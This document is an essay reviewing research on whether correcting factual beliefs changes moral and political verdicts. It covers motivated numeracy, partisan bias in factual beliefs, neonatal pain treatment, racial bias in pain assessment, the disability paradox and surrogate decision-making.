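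Meta-analyses usually express effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. Nathan Walter and colleagues (2020) combined 30 studies of political fact-checks and found an average effect on beliefs of 0.29, enough to move a person in the middle of the comparison group past about 11 per cent of its members. Effects on verdicts and behaviour are often much smaller. Seth Ariel Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur (2025) combined 41 randomised studies of ways to get people to eat less meat, with about 87,000 participants. The average effect was 0.07, enough to move the same person past about 3 per cent. This average doesn't isolate the effect of reasons on moral verdicts, because in some studies researchers rearranged menus instead of giving reasons, and people may decide that eating meat is wrong but keep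 eating it.

There are clear exceptions. Kuziemko and colleagues doubled support for the estate tax by telling people how few estates pay it. Many respondents had apparently opposed the tax because they thought it fell on ordinary families. Alexis Grigorieff, Christopher Roth and Diego Ubfal (2020) gave Americans five statistics about how many immigrants there are and what they are like. Attitudes to legal immigrants improved, most of all among Republicans and people who had started with negative views, and the improvement lasted at least a month. Corrections about what other people think can also have large effects.

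### Longer exposure and personal stories

Most of these experiments gave people a few facts and only a few minutes to consider them. A deliberative poll gives people more time and information. A random sample of the public reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small moderated groups, and questions experts from both sides. James Fishkin, Larry Diamond and colleagues organised one called *America in One Room* in Texas in September 2019, with 523 registered voters over a long weekend.

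Support for some policies fell sharply. Among Republicans, support for making unauthorised immigrants go home before applying to return legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. The opinions of people who had stayed at home changed much less.

These effects are far larger than a single statistic usually produces, but it is hard to say how much of them came from facts. The participants also heard arguments they had not considered, met people from the other party, and knew that organisers and reporters were watching. A Republican may have changed their mind about deportation because they learned that deporting millions of people would be very expensive, or because they liked an immigrant in their discussion group. The participants had also agreed to give up a weekend for politics, so they may have been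 more open to persuasion than the voters who declined.

An experiment by Michael Stagnaro and Eran Amsalem (2025) comes closer than a deliberative poll to isolating the effect of information, because participants did not have to face opponents in person. The researchers randomly assigned about 1,000 Americans either to study a large set of facts for and against gun control or not to, and paid them a little for learning. Those who studied the facts learned ones on both sides and became more moderate, and the change was still visible a month later.

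Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) measured students' moral judgments directly. They assigned discussion groups in university philosophy classes, with more than 1,300 students in all, to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 per cent of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Meat also fell from 52 to 45 per cent of the meat group's food purchases on campus, while the charity group's purchases barely changed. The students who studied meat read a philosopher's argument as well as facts about farms, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the class caused these changes.

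In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, Emily Kubin and colleagues (2021) found across many studies that people see an opponent as more rational when the opponent's view rests on personal experience than when it rests on facts. An experiment with 508 participants supported the researchers' proposed explanation, that people doubt an opponent's facts because someone can always produce another statistic, but find it harder to doubt that an opponent has suffered.

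However, people can think an opponent is rational and still disagree with them. A supporter of gun control may come to respect a woman who fought off an intruder with a pistol, for example, and still want stricter laws. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2020) tested whether doorstep conversations about unauthorised immigrants changed voters' attitudes. Conversations that used only arguments had no effect, but those in which canvasser and voter also exchanged stories without judging each other reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months (*d* = 0.08).

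A moving story can also mislead. The woman with the pistol is only one case, and to judge whether guns make homes safer, people need to know how often guns stop intruders and how often they kill someone in the family. If stories persuade when figures don't, people may become more sympathetic without becoming better informed. But a story may convey what figures leave out, such as what it is like to hide from the police for twenty years, and Firth would have counted that as part of grasping the facts.

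### Why the effects are small

Small effects could mean that people base their moral judgments on values and that facts make little difference. This explanation fits Bohm's strong retributivists well but fits the estate tax badly, because people's views of the tax changed as soon as they learned who paid it.

Correcting a factual belief may fail to change an attitude because the experimenter corrected the wrong fact. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin corrected beliefs about the number of immigrants, but someone who opposes immigration because of crime or wages has little reason to care whether immigrants make up 14 or 30 per cent of the population. Grigorieff and colleagues included facts about what immigrants are like, and attitudes changed. The results on wrongful convictions fit this explanation too, since a retributivist who cares little about deterrence still has reason to care that innocent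 people are on death row.

Alternatively, the corrections may have been too weak to change people's policy views. The gun control experiment supports this explanation, and so may the deliberative poll. But more time doesn't guarantee an effect, since a whole course in North Carolina hardly changed support for the death penalty. If a correction has already moved a belief halfway to the truth and support has changed by one point, moving the belief the rest of the way is unlikely to change support by twenty. Weakness is a more plausible explanation when people merely repeat the number they have just read. Someone can give the right figure for the foreign-born population on the next page of a survey and forget it later that day.

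Learning a fact can also leave people's answer the same but bring them closer to changing it, as learning the true injury figures did for B in the school board vote. Learning a second fact might then be enough to change their answer.

The wrong-fact explanation seems most promising for the short experiments, because presenting a different fact has sometimes had an effect where simply correcting numbers had almost none. It is less convincing for subjects such as the death penalty, where several researchers have tried many different facts over several weeks and most supporters have kept their position. Its defenders can always suggest another fact that nobody has tried. To keep the explanation testable, a researcher could ask each supporter beforehand which finding would change their mind, then give that evidence, where it exists, to a randomly chosen half of them.

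## Experiments on how values and group identity shape factual beliefs

Correcting a factual belief can also fail to settle a disagreement because the belief came from the verdict, as participants' fears for the unattended child did in the Irvine experiment. Suppose B's dislike of overriding families led B, who voted against the tackling ban, to believe that it would prevent only 2 injuries. A survey would correctly record a factual disagreement between A and B. But B has a motive to doubt the true figure or, after accepting it, to look for another reason to vote no. An analyst who counts this part of the dispute as factual will overestimate how much correct information would help resolve it.

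### Moral judgments that change beliefs about consequences

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, proposed that people often escape moral dilemmas by bringing their beliefs about an act's consequences into line with their view of the act itself. For example, someone who thinks torture is wrong in itself but can do a lot of good faces a hard choice, which they can escape by coming to believe that torture never works.

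Researchers asked people about versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person would save several others, and about real policies such as capital punishment and stem cell research. The more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. This tendency was stronger in people with firm moral convictions who thought they were well informed, according to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*.

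This correlation could run either way, since a person might decide that executions are wrong after concluding that they don't deter murder. So in a third study, Liu and Ditto gave people essays arguing that capital punishment is inherently moral or inherently immoral. The essays didn't discuss its costs or benefits, but reading them changed people's beliefs about both. This reversed the design of Vidmar and Sarat, who had given people facts and measured their verdict. Some readers may have reasoned that a policy with thoughtful moral opponents probably has practical faults too, but even they changed a factual belief without seeing any evidence about it.

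Pacific Standard suggests that the same process may explain why some opponents of abortion believe that rape cannot cause pregnancy. This false belief is convenient because it spares them from choosing between allowing an abortion and making a woman carry a rapist's child. The explanation is speculation, since nobody tested these people.

Other people then help sustain such beliefs. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, describe a process in which people come to see an issue as moral, then construct factual justifications for their position, and then hear those justifications repeated by others who share their position.

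### The skin cream and the gun ban

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thought that the group matters more than this. He used the term identity-protective cognition for the tendency to assess evidence in ways that keep one's beliefs in line with one's group. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) explain why someone might do this. One citizen's opinion about gun laws has practically no effect on crime, but a citizen whose opinion goes against the group can lose the trust of friends and even work. The value that distorts the belief is therefore loyalty, or a wish to belong, and not necessarily anything at stake in the argument about guns. They add that very few facts come to signal group membership in this way. Americans don't divide by party, for example, over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

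To test the idea, they showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. Some participants read that researchers had tried out a new skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. The groups differ in size, so the right comparison is between proportions. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 75 per cent got better, compared with 84 per cent of the 128 who didn't use it, so the cream users did worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that participants would wrongly conclude that the cream works if they only compared the 223 users who got better with the 75 who got worse, or with the 107 non-users who got better.

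For a second group of participants, they swapped the column headings, which made the cream look helpful. The remaining participants saw the same numbers presented as a study of cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The columns gave the number of cities where crime had fallen and the number where it had risen, and they again swapped the headings for some participants.

Fifty-nine per cent of participants got the problem wrong. When it was about a skin cream, liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans did about equally well, and people did better if they had scored higher on a test of numeracy, which here means both skill with numbers and a habit of using them carefully. When it was about a gun ban, people did better if the right answer supported their political side's view. This advantage was 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the more numerate.

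The gap widened because numeracy helped mostly when the right answer was welcome. It made a conservative 21 percentage points more likely to see that a table showed crime rising after a ban, and a liberal 32 points more likely to see that a table showed it falling. When the right answer was unwelcome, the improvements were 3 and 11 points, and either could have been due to chance.

Kahan and colleagues propose that nearly everyone begins with a shortcut, and that people who like the result stop there. People who dislike it have a reason to look again, but only those who are numerate are likely to find the mistake. If so, education in science and statistics would do little to end such disputes. Kahan and colleagues recommend trying to prevent facts from becoming signs of group loyalty.

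Glüer and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, argue that this explanation involves motivation to reason but not motivated reasoning. A conservative who recalculates because the first answer was unwelcome reaches the right answer by sound arithmetic, and a liberal who stops too early has been careless but hasn't distorted the evidence. The distinction matters in practice because a careless person should be easier to persuade of the right answer than someone determined to resist it.

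Even the original evidence about numeracy was uncertain. The two gaps differed by an estimated 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points.

### Whether skill with numbers makes it worse

An early dispute about replication shows that a fair test needs a large sample with varied numeracy and politics. In 2017 Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported failing to replicate the effect of numeracy. Kahan objected, in correspondence published on Andrew Gelman's blog, that they had tested too few people and that their sample varied too little in numeracy and politics. Sloman replied that each participant had worked through more problems and that the results ran systematically in the opposite direction, though he admitted that he had few conservatives. Kahan's argument was stronger, because the study had 55 participants, according to a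 commenter on the blog, and that is far too few to show reliably whether one partisan gap is larger than another.

Larger studies followed. Baker, Patel and colleagues (*Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, 2020) gave each participant six tables on subjects including climate change and health insurance, and made some of the tables easier to read. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (*Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, 2024, first published online in 2020) asked about immigration policy. Lind and colleagues asked Swedes about the effects of taking in refugees. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, 2023) used Kahan's numbers with gun control and four other topics.

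| Study | Participants | Did people err towards their own side? | Did the more numerate do so more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 in the United States | Yes | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | 1,202 in the United States | Yes | No |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 in Western Europe | Yes | No evidence of it |
| Lind and colleagues | 1,015 in Sweden | Yes | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 in the United States | Yes | No |

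However, Kahan and his co-authors reported similar findings when they repeated their experiment with a large online sample, and an independent team found the numeracy effect in Australia. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) published their plan before collecting the data for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. Stagnaro and colleagues class that study's result as mixed, while other researchers count it as a failure to replicate.

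The negative results vary in quality. Connor and colleagues recruited far fewer people than they had planned, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Baker and colleagues discovered that they had mistakenly used tables in which the shortcuts usually gave the right answer. Kahan's explanation applies only when the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so his supporters can fairly discount that study.

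The study by Stagnaro and colleagues is harder to dismiss. Kahan had argued that a proper test needed a large sample of typical Americans. Their sample was twice the size of his and came from a panel that recruits people at random, and one of the original authors agreed beforehand that it was representative enough. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their side. Numeracy improved their accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited their side. On gun control alone, the gap was 19 points among the less numerate and 2 among the more numerate, the reverse of what Kahan had found, though that difference could be due to chance.

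It is therefore fairly safe to say that people err towards their own side on such problems, but doubtful that numeracy makes this worse. More numerate people make fewer mistakes, but seem to lean towards their side about as much as everyone else. The lean doesn't always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues showed 1,114 Americans similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. This is surprising because few subjects divided the two parties more at the time.

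Another experiment bears on whether people resist the right answer or just don't work it out. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave people a table of data on whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for Islamic extremism. Participants leaned towards the answer that fitted their ideology. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced this lean only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it greatly. Many people who would not do the arithmetic, even with instructions, accepted an unwelcome result when they were given the percentages.

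### Two people who update correctly

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raise a more basic objection to experiments of this kind. When researchers switch the outcome of a study, they change both whether participants will like it and how well it fits what participants already believed. The objection also applies to experiments that attribute the same information to one party or the other, because people may sincerely think their own party is more reliable. The usual designs therefore can't show that a political motive caused the difference in people's answers.

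Differing prior beliefs could produce the pattern by themselves, as an example with two imaginary people shows. Ana thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a gun ban lowers crime, and Ben thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. Both think that a ban raises crime if it doesn't lower it, and neither cares which is true. They read a study that found that bans lower crime, and both think such studies have an even chance of being sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, while a flawed one is equally likely to report either result.

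If bans lower crime, a study has a 75 per cent chance of reporting that they do (50 from sound studies and 25 from flawed ones). If bans raise crime, the chance of that finding is only 25 per cent. The finding is three times as likely in the first case, so Ana and Ben should both multiply their odds by three. Ana's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, and Ben's from 1:4 to 3:4.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
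| Chance that bans lower crime, before reading anything | 80% | 20% |
| After a study that found they lower crime | 92% | 43% |
| After a study that found they raise crime | 57% | 8% |
| Chance that the study favouring bans was sound | 62% | 29% |

Whichever study they read, Ana will say that bans lower crime and Ben will say that they don't. Ana will also think the study favouring bans is probably sound, and Ben will think it is probably flawed. Neither has a side to protect, and both have followed the rules of probability exactly, but an observer might still accuse them of partisan bias.

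Kahan could reply that his participants only had to say what the table showed, not whether gun bans work, and that prior beliefs have no bearing on what it showed. This is a good reply to the claim that participants who answered wrongly had reasoned correctly. But as Baker and colleagues note, people often confuse what evidence implies with what they believe after considering it. A commenter on Gelman's blog worked out the skin-cream percentages correctly and still said he couldn't tell whether the cream helped, because he didn't know how the trial was run. People also have good reason to check their arithmetic when a result surprises them.

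Kahan's own data give weak evidence that expectations mattered. A participant of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed a ban raising crime than when it showed a ban lowering crime. Kahan and colleagues suggested that many people across the political spectrum expected a ban not to work. If so, this expectation changed people's answers independently of party loyalty.

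Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of political identity from that of prior beliefs by controlling for what participants already believed. People were still 8 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their political identity, and a further 6 points when it fitted their prior beliefs. This suggests that identity has some effect of its own. But the measure of prior beliefs was probably rough, as the economists' estimates of job losses were, so some of the 8 points may reflect prior beliefs that it missed. It is therefore harder to show that people's errors are motivated than to show that the errors lean towards their own side. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) rejects the claim that partisan bias is pervasive or inevitable.

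The explanations predict different responses to further evidence. If Ben reads a second, independent study finding that bans lower crime, he should become 69 per cent confident that they do, and his answer will change. But someone who mainly wants to stay on good terms with his friends has as much reason to find fault with the second study as with the first.

Real people are usually harder to classify, because values also affect which evidence they have already seen. Ben may have started at 20 per cent because he grew up among gun owners and read what they read. In that case he would be reasoning soundly from one-sided evidence, and good studies could change his mind if he came across them and trusted the researchers.

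### Paying for the right answer

Some people may also state beliefs that they don't hold. Supporters of an American president's party often report better economic conditions than its opponents do. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) used two nationally representative surveys to test whether the two sides really see the economy differently. They offered some people money for accurate answers and showed some an on-screen appeal to be accurate. Both methods reduced the difference between the parties. Since neither method gave people information about the economy, some partisans must have known, or been able to work out, an answer less flattering to their party than the one they would otherwise have given. Prior and colleagues concluded that many people treat such a question as a request for their opinion.

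Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also paid people small sums for correct answers. The payments reduced partisan gaps by an average of about 55 per cent in one experiment and 60 per cent in the other, according to figures quoted in Bet On It's *The Myth of the Rational Voter*.

Paying for correct answers has no effect on people who have no idea what the answer is, because a guess that favours their own party is as likely to be right as any other. So Bullock and colleagues also paid people for admitting that they didn't know. They found that people often recognised their own ignorance, and concluded that the gap between the parties' factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real".

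When someone states a belief out of loyalty, their moral or political verdicts aren't based on it. Suppose a Republican says that unemployment rose under a Democratic president, but gives the right answer when paid a dollar for it. Showing him the official figures won't make him reconsider his vote, because he more or less knew them already. This may be one reason corrections change policy views so little. Surveys that ask people for both their beliefs and their verdicts will also count some expressions of loyalty as factual disagreement.

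Researchers can pay people for correct answers only when they know what the correct answer is. They can do this for questions about the unemployment rate, but not for whether executions deter murder, which researchers have not established. Many factual premises in moral disputes are more like the question about executions, and people who can't look up the answer may sincerely believe whatever suits their side.

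The economist Bryan Caplan, who writes the blog Bet On It, welcomed these results but thinks that real elections resemble the unpaid condition. Nobody rewards voters for being right about the economy, so they can keep acting on the answers they give when unpaid. If he is right, beliefs that people give up when offered a small payment for correct answers may still affect which policies a country adopts.

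Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar found that much real disagreement remains even when people are paid for correct answers. Their participants could choose which news to consult, and they chose news with the same slant as the news they normally followed, according to PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020). People who do that may answer honestly and still disagree. Peterson acknowledged that the partisan gap might shrink further on subjects where being wrong has worse consequences for people.

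## Studies of how well people know others' suffering and preferences

Many moral verdicts depend on facts about what other people feel or want, such as how much a patient's back hurts or what an unconscious wife would want. No official record can settle disagreements about these facts, as it can for the unemployment rate, so the closest substitute is usually what the person says. When researchers have compared other people's beliefs with such reports, even doctors and spouses have often been wrong. It is harder to find out what people feel or want when they can't say anything.

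### Operating on newborns

Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with very little anaesthesia. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report on operations to close a blood vessel near the heart. In 77 per cent of cases, the baby received a muscle relaxant with either no anaesthetic or only nitrous oxide, which is a weak one. A muscle relaxant stops a baby from moving or crying but does not relieve pain.

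According to *Frontiers in Pain Research*, doctors believed that newborns' nervous systems were too undeveloped to feel pain and that anaesthetics would poison their hearts. *Fetal Pain* puts more weight on fear of the drugs, since many clinicians cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that babies were insensitive to pain. A doctor who thought that babies might suffer, but that pain relief might kill them, faced a terrible dilemma and may have been tempted to escape it by deciding that they felt nothing.

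Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues ran a trial with 16 premature babies who needed the operation near the heart. All of them received nitrous oxide, and some also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The babies who didn't get fentanyl had higher levels of stress hormones for up to 24 hours, needed more help from a ventilator, and had more problems with circulation and metabolism. A second trial, with 36 newborns, compared nitrous oxide with and without the anaesthetic halothane, and stress hormones again rose less in the babies who got halothane.

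A body can release stress hormones without feeling anything, so these trials did not prove that newborns suffer. They were stronger evidence against the belief about risk. The babies who got fentanyl did better, so even a doctor who still doubted that babies felt pain had a medical reason to anaesthetise them.

*To know where we came from* (Andersen, 2020) gives as much credit to personal stories, especially Jill Lawson's. Her premature son Jeffrey had heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died, and she made his case public. In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised doctors to anaesthetise newborns for surgery. Neither Lawson nor Anand had to persuade doctors that a baby's pain would matter if it existed, so the old practice looks like an error when judged by the doctors' own values.

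Outside the operating theatre, practice has changed less. *Intranasal Fentanyl in Preterm Infants Undergoing Peripherally Inserted Central Catheter Placement* reports that babies in intensive care undergo an average of 7.5 to 17.3 invasive procedures a day in the first two weeks. They receive specific pain relief less than a quarter of the time, even counting measures such as being held against their mother's skin, according to the protocol for *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia*. Caroline Hartley and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had stopped that trial after 31 babies because morphine interfered with breathing, and that they had seen no sign that it reduced pain. The old fear of opioids therefore had some basis, and a doctor who is certain that a baby is in pain may still not know how to treat it.

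### Race and pain

Adults can say that they are in pain, but doctors may not believe them. In one study of American emergency patients with broken limbs, 57 per cent of Black patients and 74 per cent of white patients received painkillers, though the two groups reported similar pain. In another study, physicians underestimated the pain of 47 per cent of Black patients and 33.5 per cent of others, compared with the patients' own ratings.

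Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs*, cited both studies and looked for a false belief that might explain their results. They asked 222 white medical students and junior doctors whether statements about biological differences between Black and white people were true. Eleven of the statements were false, and some resembled Samuel Cartwright's claims about Black people and pain. Half the trainees rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. Forty per cent of first-year students and 25 per cent of the junior doctors gave one of these ratings to the claim that Black people have thicker skin. However, "possibly true" is a weak endorsement, and the average trainee accepted only a little over one of the eleven false statements.

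The trainees also read two cases, one with a Black patient and one with a white patient, and rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10. Those who accepted many false statements rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, and their treatment recommendations were less accurate. Those who accepted few rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and showed no racial bias in treatment. Since these differences nearly cancel out, the group as a whole showed no clear bias in rating pain. The study therefore can't explain on its own why Black patients get less pain relief on average. It also doesn't show whether the false beliefs caused the low ratings, because it didn't test whether changing the beliefs would change the ratings.

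Hoffman and colleagues found a similar pattern among 92 white laypeople, but this result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. FORRT's *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, and it failed. The attempt was part of a project reported in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), which repeated 26 online experiments with samples 3.5 times as large on average and succeeded with 14. The project repeated only studies of people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so the failed attempt must have been a repeat of the study of laypeople. The finding about trainees was statistically stronger, but it would be unwise to rely heavily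 on it until someone repeats it with new trainees.

*Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) gave the same cases and statements to two AI models of early 2024. Google's Gemini Pro endorsed 24 per cent of the false statements and OpenAI's GPT-4 endorsed 9 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for Hoffman's trainees. The models did not rate Black patients' pain lower overall. False beliefs were associated with lower pain ratings for Black patients, but this analysis included Hoffman's trainees, so it isn't independent confirmation.

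People may also underestimate Black people's pain because of beliefs about hardship rather than biology. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, found that both white and Black Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain, and traced this to the idea that people of low status have been through more hardship and so feel less pain. If they are right, teaching doctors that Black people don't have thicker skin would leave much of the bias in place.

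### How good a disabled life is

In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported interviews with 153 people who had physical disabilities. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* recounts that 54.3 per cent of the interviewees with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Able-bodied people often assume that such lives are much worse. Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues (2021) surveyed 714 American physicians and found that 82 per cent thought people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people. This discrepancy is known as the disability paradox.

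Nearly half of the people Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed did not call their lives good, so their figure doesn't show that disability makes no difference. But similar gaps appear in other studies. Adults with Down syndrome rate their lives more highly than their carers do, according to *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*. *The proxy problem anatomized* reports that the parents of chronically ill teenagers seem to give the illness more weight than the teenagers do. If a doctor helps decide whether to offer a ventilator, an error of this kind can lead to the patient's death.

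Patients and healthy people may use the scale differently. A man in a wheelchair who rates his health at 7 out of 10 may be comparing himself with other people his age or with other patients. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* accepts that this happens but says research rules it out as the main cause. It considers two mistakes by healthy people more important. When they imagine being paralysed, they think about the stairs and not about the meals, friends and television that would stay the same, and they underestimate how far people adapt.

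People disagree about whether adaptation makes the reports misleading. Amartya Sen has argued that severely deprived people learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their contentment is a poor measure of how well they live. The Down syndrome review raises a similar worry, that adults with the condition may be content because they have seen too little of other lives to compare with their own. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replies in *The Minority Body* (2016) that we explain contentment this way only when we have already decided that the life is bad.

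People who have lived both with and without a condition can still disagree about how bad it is. Dylan Smith, Peter Ubel and colleagues (2006) compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients would have given up more of their remaining life to avoid a colostomy than the current patients would. Either the former patients had forgotten how well they coped, or the current patients had stopped noticing what they had lost.

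The dispute about adaptation is partly about values. A doctor who predicts that a paralysed patient will be miserable every day is factually wrong if the patient is content, however that contentment came about. But whether contentment is all that makes a life go well is a question of value. *A Matter of Taste?* adds that when people with motor neurone disease are asked about their quality of life, they seem to take their disabilities as given and report the good things they still have, rather than subtract the bad from the good. If so, a patient can truthfully call her life good and still want a cure.

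### Speaking for someone who can't

When a patient cannot decide about treatment, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies of how accurately relatives and other surrogates answer. Their later article, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, explains the method. In each study, patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imagined situations, and surrogates separately guessed their answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 situations, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* reports that the surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than those the law assigned, and that talking about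 the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, gives a median agreement of 71 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100. It includes a 1994 study in which earlier discussion did go with higher accuracy. Perhaps it matters what couples discuss, since a person who hears "I don't want to be a burden" learns little about whether their partner would want antibiotics for pneumonia.

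A high accuracy rate can also be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time about whether a patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said yes for everyone would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

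Some of these errors come from surrogates' own attitudes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people thought they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. Other surrogates may not have been trying to follow the patient's wishes. In one study that the life-story article cites, 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A daughter who knows that her father would refuse a feeding tube, but agrees to it because she thinks it will help him, has made no factual mistake about what he wants.

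### Imagining and asking

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments testing the common advice to imagine yourself in another person's place. Participants judged emotions from faces, told real smiles from fake ones, or predicted a partner's taste in films and activities, and some were told to take the other person's perspective. About two-thirds of people in a separate survey expected this instruction to help, but overall it made participants slightly less accurate (*d* = −0.23).

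In the last experiment, 104 people predicted how much their partner would agree with each of 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. The couples had been together for ten years on average. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

| Strategy | Statements predicted exactly (of 20) | Average error (points) |
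|---|---|---|
| Any method they liked | 4.9 | 1.46 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 4.0 | 1.71 |
| Asking about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 1.15 and 1.21 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.6 | 0.88 |

Random guessing would get about three right. Asking helped, but participants did not realise how much. Confidence was about the same in every group, and participants thought on average that they had got nearly 14 right when they had got about 6. If people are as confident after guessing as after asking, they have little reason to ask. People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half, so the conversation gave them answers but no deeper insight into their partner.

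Eyal and colleagues point out that even participants who got no special instructions were already thinking about someone else's mind, so imagining another person's view may still help a politician who would otherwise have forgotten to consider it. But it doesn't supply missing facts. Firth's ideal observer pictures other people's experiences vividly and correctly, while ordinary people who try to do this may picture them vividly but wrongly.

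### When nobody says what they think

Asking works less well if people hide their views. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home and husbands usually had the final say. Answering anonymously, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their session had agreed, with a reward for accuracy. About three-quarters guessed too low, although they lived near one another and on average knew half the people in the room. In a national sample, 82 per cent agreed, and 92 per cent of the men underestimated this.

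The men might have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues showed some men in the national sample a list of opinions that included this one and asked only how many they agreed with, so no individual revealed his view. They compared the answers with those of a group whose list omitted this opinion, and estimated support at 80 per cent.

The researchers told a random half of the Riyadh men the true figure for their session. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Among the uninformed men, 23 per cent chose the service, and the share was 9 points higher among the informed. Three to five months later, informed men were more likely to report that their wives had applied for a job outside the home (16 per cent against 6) or been to an interview (6 against 1). The study was too small to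 show whether more wives had found work.

Nobody has run this experiment on the Southern men who overestimate how aggressive their peers are. The Saudi result suggests that correcting such a belief could change behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that it would change verdicts. Most of the Saudi men already approved of women working and only needed to learn that their neighbours did too. Among the 65 who disapproved, the information seemed to raise sign-ups by about as much, though with so few men this could be chance. The researchers didn't ask them again whether they approved, so some may have changed their minds and others may just have stopped worrying about their reputation.

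Whether women should be allowed to work is also only part of the question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students in Riyadh, largely found the same underestimation, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about how a mother's work affects her family. A man can think his wife should be free to take a job and also believe that her working would harm their children.

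### Animals that cannot answer

*New techniques, new challenges* suggests that doctors who wonder what a breathing tube feels like to a baby can ask adults who have had one inserted while awake. But fish can't describe what being caught feels like, and common opinion is not much help because people have a motive to underrate the minds of animals they eat.

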